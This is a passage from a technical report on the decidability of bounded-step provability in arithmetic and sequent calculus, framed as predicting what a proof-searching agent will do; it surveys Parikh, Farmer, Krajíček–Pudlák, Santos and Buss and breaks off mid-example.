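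Chen and Flum's work on optimal proof systems deals with certificates for the default action. They ask for one general method of certifying that a sentence has no proof of at most n symbols. For each sentence, the certificates must have length polynomial in n, but the exponent may depend on the sentence. For a contradiction such as 0 = S0, PA itself can prove in length polynomial in n that no such proof exists. Chen and Flum show that a method for all sentences of first-order logic exists if and only if propositional logic has an optimal proof system, meaning one whose shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. Krajíček and Pudlák conjectured that no optimal system exists. Proving this would also prove that P ≠ NP, because an optimal system exists if P = NP.

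## Predicting an agent whose budget counts steps: listing proof skeletons and solving for the formulas

Infinitely many candidate proofs fit within a budget of k steps, so the predictor can't check them one at a time. But there are only finitely many ways to arrange axioms and rules in k steps, so the predictor can go through the arrangements instead and work out which sentences each one can prove.

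Logicians call such an arrangement a proof skeleton. It records which axiom or rule justifies each line, and which earlier lines the rule uses, but leaves out the formulas. Parikh (1973), in *Some results on the length of proofs*, introduced the idea under the name "proof analysis". The method built on it goes as follows:

1. List every proof skeleton with at most k steps.
2. Turn each skeleton into equations between unknown formulas and terms. (A term is an expression for a number, such as S0 + x.)
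3. Solve the equations by unification, which means finding substitutions for the unknowns that make the two sides of each equation identical.
4. Test whether the agent's target sentence is an instance of a solution.

The target is provable in k steps exactly when it is an instance for at least one skeleton, so checking the skeletons is enough to predict which action an agent that searches its whole budget will take.

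### Listing the skeletons

Take a small system with three of the axiom schemata from Santos's version of PA, and modus ponens as its only rule:

- L1: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- L2: A → (B → A)
- L3: (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

As in Santos's count, a step is one application of a rule, and a derivation used twice counts twice. MP(X, Y) stands for modus ponens applied to the results of X and Y, where Y supplies the implication and X its left-hand side.

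With no applications, the only skeletons are the three axioms. With one application, there are three choices for X and three for Y, which makes 9. With two applications, either X or Y is one of those 9 skeletons and the other is an axiom. That gives 9 × 3 = 27 skeletons in each case, or 54 in all. An agent with a budget of two steps therefore has 3 + 9 + 54 = 66 skeletons.

The number of skeletons grows quickly with the number of applications, from 405 with exactly three to almost 3 billion with exactly ten. Santos's full version of PA has 19 axioms and schemata, and generalisation as a further rule, so even a budget of two steps allows 15,219 skeletons.

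The list of skeletons is different for an agent that counts lines and can reuse them. In the small system, line n is either one of the three axioms or follows by modus ponens from two earlier lines, which gives 3 + (n − 1)² options. There are 3 × 4 × 7 × 12 × 19 = 19,152 skeletons with five lines, though many of them contain lines that don't contribute to the conclusion.

The list is finite only if the system has finitely many schemata and rules. Buss gives an example of a system without this property in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*. He numbers all the proofs in PA and, whenever proof number n proves a sentence A, takes A ∧ (S^n 0 = S^n 0) as an axiom. A computer can recognise these axioms, because it can recover the proof from n and check it. Every theorem A of PA then has a proof with the same small number of steps, which starts from the axiom containing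 A and drops the second half. With a budget of that size, an agent could prove every theorem of PA, so predicting the agent would require deciding provability in PA, which no algorithm can do. Parikh excluded such systems by requiring a finite set of schematic rules.

### First-order unification

Turning a skeleton into equations is useful only if the predictor can solve them. When the unknowns are whole terms, the task is first-order unification. For example, let x, y and z be unknown terms in the equation

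x + Sy = S0 + z

The two sides become identical if x is S0 and z is Sy, whatever y is. Krajíček and Pudlák call a solution most general if every other solution comes from it by further substitution. Here, substituting 0 for y in the solution above gives the solution with y = 0 and z = S0.

Unification compares expressions without evaluating them. S0 + 0 and S0 don't unify, even though they name the same number, because no substitution makes them the same string of symbols.

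An algorithm that goes back to Jacques Herbrand and J. A. Robinson compares the two sides from the outside in and fills in unknowns as it goes. It always halts, either with a most general solution or with a proof that there is none. It finds no solution when the two sides have different symbols in the same place, as in Sx = 0, or when an unknown would have to contain itself, as in x = Sx.

The same algorithm works for formulas in the small system. The unknowns are A, B and C, and → and ¬ replace the + and S used in terms.

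### A worked example

Santos works through the skeleton MP(L2, MP(L2, L1)). It uses L2 twice, and the two copies may involve different formulas, so each needs its own letters:

- L1: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- the inner copy of L2: D → (E → D)
- the outer copy of L2: F → (G → F)

Let X be the result of the inner application of modus ponens and Y the result of the whole proof. Modus ponens needs an implication whose left-hand side is the other premise, which gives two equations:

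(A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)) = (D → (E → D)) → X

X = (F → (G → F)) → Y

In the equation for L1, A → (B → C) must be the same formula as D → (E → D), so D is A, E is B, and C is A. X is therefore (A → B) → (A → A).

With this value of X, the other equation requires A → B to be the same formula as F → (G → F), so F is A and B is G → A. The final result Y is A → A, or φ → φ in Santos's notation.

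Substituting the values into the axioms gives the five-line proof of A → A from the start of the report, with G in place of B. The equations don't restrict G, so unification covers all infinitely many versions of this proof at once by leaving G unknown.

Because A → A is the most general result, every proof with this skeleton ends in a formula of the form A → A. A predictor whose target doesn't have that form can rule out all the proofs with this skeleton, however large their formulas.

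According to Buss's survey, Parikh proved that one can compute such equations for any skeleton in any system with finitely many schematic rules. The number of equations is at most the number of steps times the largest number of premises in any rule. Some schemata have conditions, such as "x does not occur free in A", and a solution must meet those too.

### Predicting agents from the list

Suppose an agent with a budget of two steps searches for a proof of 0 = S0 → 0 = S0 in the small system. (The system has no axioms about numbers, so the equations are only examples of formulas.) The target is A → A with 0 = S0 as A, so the agent takes its non-default action, and the predictor doesn't need to look at any other skeleton.

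Another agent has the target (0 = 0 → 0 = S0) → (0 = 0 → 0 = 0). Its two sides are different formulas, so it is not an instance of A → A and has no proof with the skeleton MP(L2, MP(L2, L1)). But it would be a mistake to predict the default action on this evidence. Here are the most general results of the nine skeletons with one application:

| Skeleton | Most general result |
|---|---|
| MP(L1, L1) | ((A → (B → C)) → (A → B)) → ((A → (B → C)) → (A → C)) |
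| MP(L2, L1) | (A → B) → (A → A) |
| MP(L3, L1) | ((¬A → ¬B) → B) → ((¬A → ¬B) → A) |
| MP(L1, L2) | D → ((A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))) |
| MP(L2, L2) | C → (A → (B → A)) |
| MP(L3, L2) | C → ((¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)) |
| MP(L1, L3), MP(L2, L3), MP(L3, L3) | none |

The target matches the result of MP(L2, L1), with 0 = 0 as A and 0 = S0 as B. So this agent also takes its non-default action, and would do so even with a budget of one step.

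The three skeletons in the last row have no solution because L3 needs a premise of the form ¬A → ¬B. That premise has a negation on the right, but all three axioms have an implication there.

To predict the default action, the predictor has to rule out all 66 skeletons. Take an agent whose target is 0 = 0 → (0 = S0 → 0 = S0). This is a tautology, so a truth table doesn't help. Exactly half of the skeletons, 33, have no solution. One of them is MP(L2, MP(L1, L1)), for which B would have to be the same formula as A → (B → C), which contains B. The other 33 skeletons each have a most general result, and none of these matches the target:

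- Nineteen results have an implication as their left-hand side, but the left-hand side of the target is 0 = 0.
- Four are A → (B → A), once as an axiom and three times by a detour. With 0 = 0 as A, the last equation would have to be 0 = 0, but it is 0 = S0.
- One is A → A, and the two sides of the target are different.
- Nine consist of an arbitrary formula, an arrow, and a result that takes at most one application. To match the target, 0 = S0 → 0 = S0 would need a proof with at most one application. It is not an instance of any of the three axioms or of any result in the table, so it has no such proof.

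The agent therefore takes its default action. With a budget of three steps, it would do the opposite, because the proof MP(MP(L2, MP(L2, L1)), L2) first derives 0 = S0 → 0 = S0 and then puts 0 = 0 in front of it.

The 33 results don't depend on the target, so an overseer with many agents of this kind can compute them once and test each new target against them. An agent can use the same list to search the proofs within its own budget, so it reaches its default action in finite time without a cap on symbols.

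### Parikh's bound on connectives

PA also has quantifiers and terms. If the predictor at first ignores the terms and treats all equations between numbers as alike, the task is still first-order unification, with ∀x as one more symbol like ¬. Solving it gives the arrangement of connectives and quantifiers in every formula in the proof.

Any formula still unknown at the end can be something short, such as 0 = 0. Long chains of connectives are therefore needed only when the target or the skeleton requires them. Parikh turned this into a bound, which Buss states as follows. If a formula has a proof of at most k lines, it has one of at most k lines in which no formula contains more than ℓ connectives, where ℓ depends only on k and the logical complexity of the formula being proved.

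Krajíček and Pudlák show how to calculate such bounds. If a set of equations has v unknowns and its expressions are nested at most d deep, then a most general solution makes them at most (v + 1) × d deep. The worked example has nine unknowns and a depth of 3, so the bound is 30. The deepest formula in the finished proof has a depth of only 4, so the bound can be much higher than needed, but it still makes the search for connectives finite.

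In a language without function symbols, this would nearly finish the predictor's work. Terms would be single symbols, so a limit on connectives would also limit the length of formulas. Krajíček and Pudlák prove this for LK, Gentzen's sequent calculus for first-order logic. Each line of an LK proof is a sequent, which has a list of formulas on either side of an arrow. It means that if every formula on the left holds, then at least one on the right holds. If a sequent without function symbols has m symbols and a proof of k lines, then it also has a proof with the same skeleton and at most 2^(m + c·k) symbols, for some constant c. A predictor could search all proofs up to that size and keep only those with at most k lines.

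In arithmetic, the formula S^n 0 = S^n 0 contains no connectives, however large n is. Parikh's bound therefore does not limit n, and the predictor still has to work out which terms the proof needs.

### How quantifiers make the terms hard to find

Terms enter a proof through the axiom schema (∀x. A) → A(t), where A(t) is the formula A with the term t in place of x. This causes no difficulty in some proofs, such as the three-line proof of S^n 0 + 0 = S^n 0. Its premise is the axiom ∀x. x + 0 = x, so A is x + 0 = x and the most general result is t + 0 = t, where only t is unknown. The target S^5 0 + 0 = S^5 0 matches when t is S^5 0, but S^5 0 + 0 = S^4 0 doesn't match, because t would have to be two different terms.

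The task is harder when the proof derives ∀x. A in some other way, for example by induction, and A itself is unknown. Suppose that the target is S0 = S0 and that the last step of the skeleton obtains it from some ∀x. A. There are seven possibilities for A:

- x = x, x = S0 or S0 = x, if t is S0
- Sx = Sx, Sx = S0 or S0 = Sx, if t is 0
- S0 = S0, with any t, since x doesn't occur in it

None of these is a most general solution that covers the others, so the predictor has to try each one in the rest of the skeleton, where they behave very differently. For example, ∀x. x = x is an axiom of PA, but ∀x. x = S0 is false.

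This is a case of second-order unification, in which an unknown can be an expression with a gap. F(t) stands for the expression F with t in its gap. With only known symbols on the other side of the equation, as in the example of S0 = S0, the possibilities are finite in number. With unknowns on both sides there may be infinitely many. Levy, in *On the Limits of Second-Order Unification*, gives an example that, with S as the function symbol, reads

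F(Sa) = S(F(a))

One solution is F(x) = x, which makes both sides Sa. Another is F(x) = Sx, which makes both sides SSa. In general, F(x) = S^n x is a solution for every n, and no finite list of most general solutions covers them all.

The unknown expressions come from the axiom schemata. *Length of Proofs and Unification Theory* (Farmer 1984) explains that unification must be second-order because first-order proof systems use schemata with second-order variables, such as the A in A(t). *A Unification-Theoretic Method for Investigating the k-Provability Problem* (Farmer 1991) shows that for every first-order system with finitely many schemata and rules, the k-provability problem reduces to what is essentially second-order unification. By solving special cases, Farmer settled the problem for several systems, including some formulations of arithmetic.

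### Goldfarb's theorem

In 1981, Warren Goldfarb proved that second-order unification is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every set of such equations whether it has a solution. Goldfarb encoded ordinary arithmetic as unification problems, and Krajíček and Pudlák give a simpler version of the proof.

In Levy's example, the equation F(Sa) = S(F(a)) forces F(x) to be S^n x for some n, so F can represent the number n.

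Addition is almost as easy. If F, G and H stand for p, q and m in this way, then F(G(a)) puts q successor signs inside p others, so F(G(a)) = H(a) holds exactly when p + q = m.

Multiplication needs a symbol with two arguments, such as +, to string terms together into a table. Here is how the equations express 3 × 2 = 6. The unknown is a table T, whose correct value is the list of pairs

(3, 1), (0, 0)

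A substitution adds 3 to the first number in every pair and 1 to the second, and puts a new (0, 0) at the end. The result is

(6, 2), (3, 1), (0, 0)

This is T with (6, 2) in front. For general p, q and m, the equation requires that adding p and 1 in this way turns T into T with (m, q) in front. In each pair in the table, the first number must then be p more than the first number in the next pair, and the second must be 1 more than the second, down to (0, 0). The equation therefore has a solution only if m = p × q.

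With addition and multiplication available, one can translate any polynomial equation into a second-order unification problem that is solvable exactly when the equation has a solution in the natural numbers. By a theorem of Yuri Matiyasevich, no algorithm can decide whether such a solution exists for every polynomial equation, so no algorithm can decide second-order unification either.

The undecidability depends on the symbol with two arguments, since Farmer found an algorithm for the case in which every function symbol takes one argument, as S does. Farmer's thesis shows that adding one binary symbol makes the problem undecidable, even if no unknown takes more than one argument. *Simple second-order languages for which unification is undecidable* (Farmer 1991) strengthens this result by showing that the problem remains undecidable even when the number of unknowns with gaps is limited to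 some fixed number. The usual language of PA has two binary symbols, + and ·, so no algorithm can solve all second-order unification problems in that language.

### Why k-provability could still be decidable

Farmer's reduction shows that an algorithm that solved every second-order unification problem could also solve k-provability, but it doesn't show the converse. Goldfarb's theorem therefore doesn't show that k-provability is undecidable, since the equations that come from k-step proofs might all be easy to solve. Similarly, an algorithm that decided the truth of every sentence of arithmetic could tell us whether 91 is prime. No such algorithm exists, but we can still easily find that 91 is 7 × 13.

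A proof that k-provability is undecidable in some system would have to translate an undecidable problem into questions about k-step proofs. Krajíček and Pudlák did something close to this in 1988, following similar work by V. P. Orevkov. They constructed skeletons in LK such that, for each one, no algorithm can determine which sequents have a proof with that skeleton. The method of this section therefore can't work for every skeleton in LK.

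Even this did not settle k-provability for LK, which Krajíček and Pudlák left open. Their sequents have the form A ⇒ A, P(S^n 0), which means "if A, then A or P(S^n 0)". For some choices of A, P and the skeleton, it is undecidable for which n the sequent has a proof with that skeleton. But every one of these sequents also has a two-line proof with a different skeleton, so the undecidability does not extend to k-provability. The two-line proof starts from the axiom A ⇒ A and adds P(S^n 0) on the right by the weakening rule. An agent with such a target and a budget of at least two lines therefore takes its non-default action for every n, and a predictor can know this without working out which n the first skeleton works for.

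An undecidability proof therefore needs sentences that have no easy alternative proof within the budget. Buss later found such sentences for a version of LK by using a variant of unification with partial substitution.

When the equations for some skeletons are difficult, the predictor can first check each skeleton's logical structure by first-order unification, which always halts and can rule out a skeleton before any terms are considered. If every skeleton fails this check, the agent takes its default action. Otherwise, the predictor can try terms one after another in the remaining skeletons, which will find a proof if there is one. The predictor can get stuck only if this search goes on without finding a solution.

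For LK, Krajíček and Pudlák give another way to predict some default actions. They show that if a sequent of m symbols has a proof of k lines, it has a proof whose size is below a computable limit. The predictor can search all proofs of the sequent up to this limit, and if it finds none, the agent takes its default action. Finding a proof may not help, because it can have far more than k lines. The limit is also a tower of exponentials whose height grows with k + m, so nobody could carry out this search for budgets of any interest.

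## Formulations of arithmetic for which step-counted prediction works

The skeleton method can fail to find the terms it needs, because no algorithm can solve every set of equations for unknown terms. Whether the difficult equations arise depends on the exact form of the agent's axioms. A predictor may be able to solve every equation that arises in one version of PA but not in another version with the same theorems. Nobody knows whether a general prediction method exists for the usual version.

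### Addition and multiplication as relations

In *Some results on the length of proofs*, Parikh proved that k-provability, where k is the budget in lines, is decidable for PA*, a version of PA with full induction but without the function symbols + and ·. PA* replaces them with three-place relations, written here as Add(x, y, z) for "x plus y is z" and Mul(x, y, z) for "x times y is z". The sentence S^n 0 + 0 = S^n 0 becomes Add(S^n 0, 0, S^n 0).

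With + and · removed, S is the only function symbol, so every term is 0 or a variable with some number of successor signs in front. The predictor needs only that number and the symbol at the end to describe an unknown term. Substitution adds the numbers of successor signs, since replacing x with S^m y in S^n x gives S^(n+m) y.

Suppose that the target is Add(S^7 0, 0, S^7 0), and that the last step of the skeleton obtains it by substituting S^r 0 for x in Add(S^p x, 0, S^q x), where p, q and r are unknown. The predictor gets two equations:

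p + r = 7

q + r = 7

The two equations have eight solutions, one for each r from 0 to 7, but the predictor doesn't have to list them and can carry the equations into the rest of the skeleton. Even F(Sa) = S(F(a)), which has infinitely many solutions, causes no problem, because it becomes p + 1 = 1 + p, which holds for every p.

Parikh's bound on connectives leaves finitely many ways to fill in the logical structure of a proof. For each one, whether suitable terms exist becomes a question about sums of unknown whole numbers. Buss explains that one can therefore express the whole k-provability problem for PA* in Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that an algorithm can decide every sentence of that theory.

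PA* does more than hide the large terms that one can build with +. It turns them into formulas with many connectives, and Parikh's bound limits the number of connectives. In PA, (S0 + S0) + 0 = S0 + S0 has a three-line proof, which substitutes S0 + S0 for x in ∀x. x + 0 = x. In PA* the same claim becomes ∃z. (Add(S0, S0, z) ∧ Add(z, 0, z)), and its proof also has to show that S0 and S0 have a sum. Each further + in the original term adds another Add and another connective to the formula.

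Because the change also affects the lengths of proofs, a prediction for a budget of k lines in PA* doesn't carry over to PA.

### A different instantiation axiom

Another approach keeps + and · as function symbols and changes the instantiation schema (∀x. A) → A(t), through which terms enter a proof. The budget again counts lines. According to Buss, Farmer showed that k-provability for PA is decidable if one modifies this schema. Santos adds that the result holds for several formulations that replace the schema with others.

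The following replacement is not necessarily one of Farmer's, but it shows why such a change can help. Take the schema (∀x. A) → A, which removes the quantifier and substitutes nothing. To reach S^5 0 + 0 = S^5 0 from ∀x. x + 0 = x, a proof now has to go through equality:

1. x + 0 = x, from the axiom
2. x = S^5 0 → S^5 0 + 0 = S^5 0, from line 1 and schemata such as r = s → r + u = s + u
3. S^5 0 + 0 = S^5 0, because some x is equal to S^5 0

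Lines 2 and 3 each stand for several formal lines. The unknowns in these schemata are whole formulas such as A or whole terms such as r, s and u, so the predictor needs only first-order unification.

The induction schema also substitutes into an unknown formula, since it mentions A(0) and A(Sx). One can avoid this by writing "A holds of 0" as ∀x. (x = 0 → A) and treating A(Sx) similarly. Some schemata carry conditions such as "x does not occur in t", but these cause no trouble because, as Krajíček and Pudlák point out, if any solution satisfies such conditions, so does every most general solution.

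The drawback is that instantiation is no longer a single step. The number of steps depends on how many times x occurs in A and how deeply those occurrences are nested, but not on the size of t. A designer who moves an agent to such a system also has to choose a new k.

### Proofs without the cut rule

*The k-Provability Problem for Gentzen-Style Sequent Systems* (Farmer, 1989) proves that k-provability is decidable for LK without the cut rule and with finitely many individual axioms added. The budget counts lines, which in LK are sequents.

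In its simplest form, the cut rule derives C ⇒ B from C ⇒ A and A ⇒ B. The formula A disappears, so a predictor who works backwards from the target can't tell what A was. (Modus ponens causes the same difficulty.) The other rules of LK keep the formulas of their premises or build larger ones from them. They can remove only terms, which some rules replace with quantified variables.

Krajíček and Pudlák describe how to work backwards through a skeleton without cuts. Take the target

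∀x. x + 0 = x ⇒ S^5 0 + 0 = S^5 0

and a skeleton that consists of an axiom A ⇒ A and the rule that introduces ∀ on the left. Undoing the rule removes the quantifier and puts a new unknown a in place of x:

a + 0 = a ⇒ S^5 0 + 0 = S^5 0

An axiom has the same formula on both sides, so a must be S^5 0. The formula under the quantifier was given from the start, so the predictor only had to find the term, which it can again do by first-order unification.

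Krajíček and Pudlák also bound the size of the resulting proof. Suppose a sequent of m symbols has a cut-free proof of k lines. If its function symbols take at most one argument, it has a proof with the same skeleton and at most k^3 · m^2 symbols. If some take two arguments, as + does, and none take more, the bound is 2^(km). Both bounds hold for large enough k and m.

An agent that can't use cuts is easier to predict, but it proves much less within its budget. Gentzen showed that LK without extra axioms proves the same theorems with or without cut. But removing the cuts can lengthen a proof enormously, and Krajíček and Pudlák note that no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the increase.

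Extra axioms cause a further problem. If one adds ∀x. x + 0 = x as the sequent ⇒ ∀x. x + 0 = x, then without cut one can't derive even ⇒ S0 + 0 = S0, because no other rule removes a quantifier. A designer can avoid this by putting the axiom on the left of the target, as in the example above. Since PA has infinitely many induction axioms, Farmer's result applies only to a finite selection of them.

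### The usual axioms with a small budget

Santos and Reinhard Kahle keep the usual axioms of PA and ask for which k the skeleton method still works. The budget counts rule applications.

The method finds the terms with a unification algorithm that solves only some equations. Santos describes one such algorithm and allows others in its place. His algorithm stops and outputs "problem" if, for example, the same unknown term appears on both sides of an equation, as F does in F(Sa) = S(F(a)).

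A skeleton is grounded for an algorithm if the algorithm successfully processes the whole skeleton. A number k is grounded if every skeleton with at most k steps is grounded. Santos proves that for a grounded k, a sentence has a proof of at most k steps exactly when it is an instance of one of the finitely many schemata that the algorithm computes for those skeletons. A predictor can check this, so k-step provability is decidable for that k.

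The definition needs a small repair. Santos's construction also leaves out any skeleton it rejects because no proof can have that shape. Twelve of the 19 axioms and schemata in his version of PA begin with ∀, so they can't supply the implication for modus ponens. This rules out 12 × 19 = 228 of the 361 skeletons that consist of a single modus ponens. Read literally, the definition therefore makes 0 the only grounded number. But the theorem only needs every skeleton to be settled, so a skeleton that the algorithm correctly shows to be impossible should count as grounded.

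With this repair, one can check by hand that k = 1 qualifies. The instantiation schema needs a premise of the form ∀x. A, and at this stage only the twelve axioms that begin with ∀ have that form. Their formulas are known, so only t is unknown. The induction schema can't supply the implication, because its left-hand side is a conjunction and no axiom is a conjunction. When either schema serves as the other premise, its substituted part only has to match a single letter or an implication between letters.

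The check also shows exactly which equations PA proves in one step:

- t = t
- t + 0 = t
- t · 0 = 0

Here t can be any term. An agent with a budget of one step and the target S0 + S0 = SS0 therefore takes its default action, even though PA can prove the target in more steps.

In PA with the usual axioms, the grounded numbers have an upper bound. Santos and Kahle call k stable if, for each skeleton with at most k steps, some finite list of schemata covers exactly the sentences that have a proof with that skeleton. Every grounded number is stable, though the list for a stable number might be hard to find. If every k were stable, an algorithm could decide for any given skeleton which sentences have a proof with it. For some skeletons in this formulation, no such algorithm exists, so there is a largest stable number, but the argument doesn't give its value.

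A predictor can check whether a particular k is grounded by running the algorithm on every skeleton with at most k steps. Santos believes that his algorithm always halts but has no proof. Skeletons that use only modus ponens and the three propositional schemata cause no trouble, however many steps they have, because they contain no terms to solve for.

The table lists these results with two others for LK: the case without function symbols from the previous section and Buss's negative result.

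| System | Unit | Is k-provability decidable? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA* (addition and multiplication as relations) | lines | yes | Parikh |
| PA with certain other instantiation schemata | lines | yes | Farmer |
| LK without cut, plus finitely many axioms | lines | yes | Farmer |
| LK without function symbols | lines | yes | Krajíček and Pudlák |
| PA with the usual axioms, k grounded | rule applications | yes, for each such k | Santos |
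| PA with the usual axioms, every k | rule applications or lines | open | Santos |
| LK with S, a binary function symbol and enough binary relation symbols | distinct sequents | no | Buss |

### What a bound on symbols has to do

In each system where the answer is "yes" for every k, one can compute how large a proof the predictor needs to consider. Two theorems in Santos's thesis make this precise and together give the following criterion.

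A single algorithm decides k-step provability for every sentence and every k if and only if there is a computable function f such that every sentence φ provable in at most k steps has a proof with at most k steps and at most f(k, φ) symbols.

Suppose first that the algorithm exists. To compute f(k, φ), run it on φ and k. If the answer is no, let f(k, φ) be 0. If the answer is yes, go through all proofs in order of length until one of them proves φ in at most k steps, and let f(k, φ) be its number of symbols. This search always ends, because the algorithm has already established that such a proof exists. The function is therefore computable for every input, and it has the required property. (Santos's statement of this half mentions only the limit on symbols, but his proof measures a proof with at most k steps, so it gives the stronger version.)

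Now suppose that f exists. Given φ and k, compute f(k, φ) and run a capped search up to that many symbols, accepting only proofs with at most k steps. If it finds none, then φ has no such proof of any size, because f guarantees that one of them would have been within the cap. ∎

An agent whose symbol cap is f(k, φ) therefore never misses a proof within its step budget. By the criterion, such a cap exists for the versions of PA that Farmer proved decidable. Santos points out that this answers a question of Krajíček's for those versions.

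### A bound on the wrong proof

The function f has to bound the size of a proof of φ that has at most k steps. If it just bounds the size of some proof of φ, regardless of the number of steps, a search up to that bound may find only proofs with more than k steps. A much larger proof with at most k steps may still exist, so the predictor can't tell what the agent will do.

Krajíček and Pudlák's bound for LK with cuts, the tower of exponentials from the previous section, is of this weaker kind. They remove the cuts from a k-line proof, which can add a huge number of lines, and then bound the terms in the resulting proof. The small proof they guarantee is therefore different from the k-line proof they started with. They remark that one must in general change a proof's structure to make it small, because replacing its terms with shorter ones isn't enough.

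The proof of a later theorem in Santos's thesis, Theorem 4.7.2, doesn't account for this difference. The theorem states that k-step provability is decidable for any finitely axiomatised theory and any fixed k. The decision procedure uses a computable bound on the number of symbols in some proof. It searches all strings up to that bound for a proof with at most k steps, and answers no if it finds none. But the proof within the bound may have more than k steps, so the search can miss a k-step proof with more symbols and wrongly answer no.

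The same argument would apply to LK, where Krajíček and Pudlák provide the bound. It would show that k-provability is decidable for every fixed k, whereas Buss proved that it is undecidable for some fixed k. Buss notes that his result also holds for tree-form proofs, which are what Krajíček and Pudlák measure. Santos assumes in that chapter that the theory extends PA, so LK alone is not a direct counterexample to the theorem. But the proof never uses that assumption. The theorem might be true of some theories, but a predictor shouldn't rely on it without another proof.

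The theorem that Santos derives from it still holds. It says that for each k, there is a computable function that bounds the code number of some proof of each sentence provable in k steps. This follows directly from the symbol bound, because that proof may have any number of steps.

### Where PA with the usual axioms stands

Santos lists k-provability for PA with the usual instantiation schema as an open problem in his 2023 thesis, as he and Kahle did in 2021. No solution seems to have appeared since.

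Part of what the criterion requires is already known. Krajíček gives an explicit form of Parikh's bound on connectives, which covers PA. If a formula of depth d (one whose connectives and quantifiers are nested d deep) has a proof of at most k lines, then it has a proof of at most k lines in which no formula is deeper than c·k + d, where c depends only on the proof system.

A formula of depth D contains at most 2^D equations, so the whole proof contains at most k · 2^(c·k + d) equations. Each equation has two terms, so the predictor can also bound the number of terms in the proof. The only open question is how large those terms have to be.

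These methods don't settle the question either way. Santos's lists of schemata can't cover every k, because of the largest stable number. Krajíček and Pudlák say that theories with axiom schemata, such as PA, need a different approach from theirs. On the negative side, Buss writes that his proof does not seem to apply immediately to all the usual systems of first-order logic, though he thinks it could probably be adapted to many of them. Buss's proof also needs several binary relation symbols, while the only relation symbol in Santos's version of PA is =.

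It could also turn out that k-provability is decidable for each k separately, but no single algorithm works for all k. An algorithm for k = 20 would still be enough for a predictor that only meets agents with a budget of 20 steps.

### Predicting an agent that searches standard PA

A predictor facing an agent with a step budget in standard PA should first ask how the agent stops searching. No known program applies the ideal rule in this system, so a working agent almost certainly also has a cap on symbols or running time, and the predictor may be able to repeat its search.

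If the agent is only an ideal rule, or its cap is too large for the predictor to search, the predictor can run three procedures side by side:

1. Look for a proof of the target with at most k steps, trying larger and larger candidates. If one turns up, predict the non-default action.
2. Look for a reason why the target has no proof at all, for example that it is false. If there is one, predict the default action.
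3. Run Santos's algorithm on every skeleton with at most k steps. If it settles all of them and the target is not an instance of any result, predict the default action.

The third procedure is useful even if k is not grounded. The predictor no longer has to consider the skeletons that the algorithm settles, so the search for a proof can concentrate on the others.

If none of the procedures has finished when the predictor needs an answer, it should predict "unknown", however long the search for a proof has run. An overseer should then let the agent run only if both of its actions are acceptable.

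An overseer who helps design the agent can avoid the problem by adding a cap on proof symbols, low enough that all proofs under it can be searched, or by having the agent search in a system with decidable k-provability, such as PA*. The second option requires the overseer to translate the target sentence into that system and choose a new k.

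## A proof system in which step-counted prediction is impossible

Whether a general prediction method exists for standard PA is an open question. For LK, Gentzen's sequent calculus, Buss proved in 1991 that there is none. Buss's theorem is as follows:

For every recursively enumerable set X, there is a formula A(x) and a number k such that, for all n, n is in X if and only if the sequent ⇒ A(S^n 0) has an LK proof with at most k distinct sequents.

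The formula and the budget depend on X but not on n. The language must contain at least the successor symbol S, a binary function symbol (written ∘ here) and infinitely many binary relation symbols, although finitely many relation symbols are enough for any particular X. "Distinct" means that a sequent counts once however often the proof uses it. The theorem also holds for proofs in tree form, where every use counts.

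### An agent that cooperates if a program halts

Let X be the set of all n such that program n halts, where all computer programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. X is recursively enumerable, because one can run all the programs side by side and list each one's number when it halts. The theorem then gives a formula A(x) and a budget k. On input n, the agent cooperates if A(S^n 0) has an LK proof with at most k distinct sequents, and otherwise defects by default. It therefore cooperates exactly when program n halts.

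If a predictor had an algorithm that gave the right answer for every n, anyone could find out whether a program halts by looking up its number and using the algorithm to predict what the agent does on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts, so the predictor can't have such an algorithm. Knowing the budget and the formula in advance doesn't help the predictor, because the budget is the same k for every input and only the numeral in the formula changes.

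If program n does halt, the predictor can eventually find out by running it. The difficulty is in predicting the default action.

This agent follows the ideal rule. An open-ended search for the same proofs is just as hard to predict, because it cooperates if program n halts and otherwise runs forever. The argument doesn't apply to an agent with a cap on symbols or running time, because the predictor can repeat the agent's search.

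The theorem rules out a single method for all n, but it doesn't make the agent's action on any particular input unknowable. Many inputs are easy, such as a program that prints one word and stops, or one that only repeats the same instruction. A harder one is a program that searches for a proof of 0 = S0 in PA. If PA is consistent, the program never halts and the agent defects, but PA can't prove that the agent defects. Such a proof would also show that the program never halts, and so that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. A predictor who assumes that PA is consistent gets the right answer at once.

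### Equations that force a term to be a number

The proof of the theorem starts with equations between unknown terms, like those that Goldfarb proved undecidable, but with a looser kind of substitution. The equation β(s//a) = t holds if replacing all, some or none of the a's in the term β with s can produce t. Buss calls this partial substitution, and it matches what a quantifier step can do in LK. From P(a, a), one step can derive ∃y P(y, y), ∃y P(a, y) or ∃y P(y, a), depending on which a's it replaces.

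The equation

β(Sa//a) = Sβ

has exactly the solutions a, Sa, SSa and so on. Since the right-hand side starts with S, β must either be a, which becomes Sa, or start with S itself. If it starts with S, one can remove an S from each side and repeat the argument with a shorter term. The term S^p a can therefore represent the number p.

Let β₁, β₂ and β₃ each satisfy this equation, so that they represent three numbers. Two more equations make the third number the sum of the others:

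β₁(Sβ₂//a) = Sβ₃

β₁(SSβ₂//a) = SSβ₃

For 2 + 3, β₁ is SSa and β₂ is SSSa. In the first equation, replacing the a in SSa with SSSSa gives S^6 a, so β₃ is S^5 a. But partial substitution also allows leaving the a unchanged, which gives SSa = Sβ₃, so β₃ is Sa. The first equation therefore allows 5 or 1. In the second equation, replacing the a gives S^7 a, so β₃ is S^5 a, while leaving it unchanged makes β₃ equal to a. The second equation therefore allows 5 or 0, so only 5 satisfies both equations.

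For multiplication, Buss uses a table of pairs like the one in the earlier example of 3 × 2 = 6, which was (3, 1), (0, 0). A partial substitution could skip some of the entries and leave wrong numbers in the table. To prevent this, he writes each pair twice, once with the letters a and b and once with a′ and b′:

(3, 1), (3, 1)′, (0, 0), (0, 0)′

One substitution adds 3 and 1 to each plain pair and gives it a prime, takes the prime off each primed pair, and puts a new (0, 0)′ at the end. The result is

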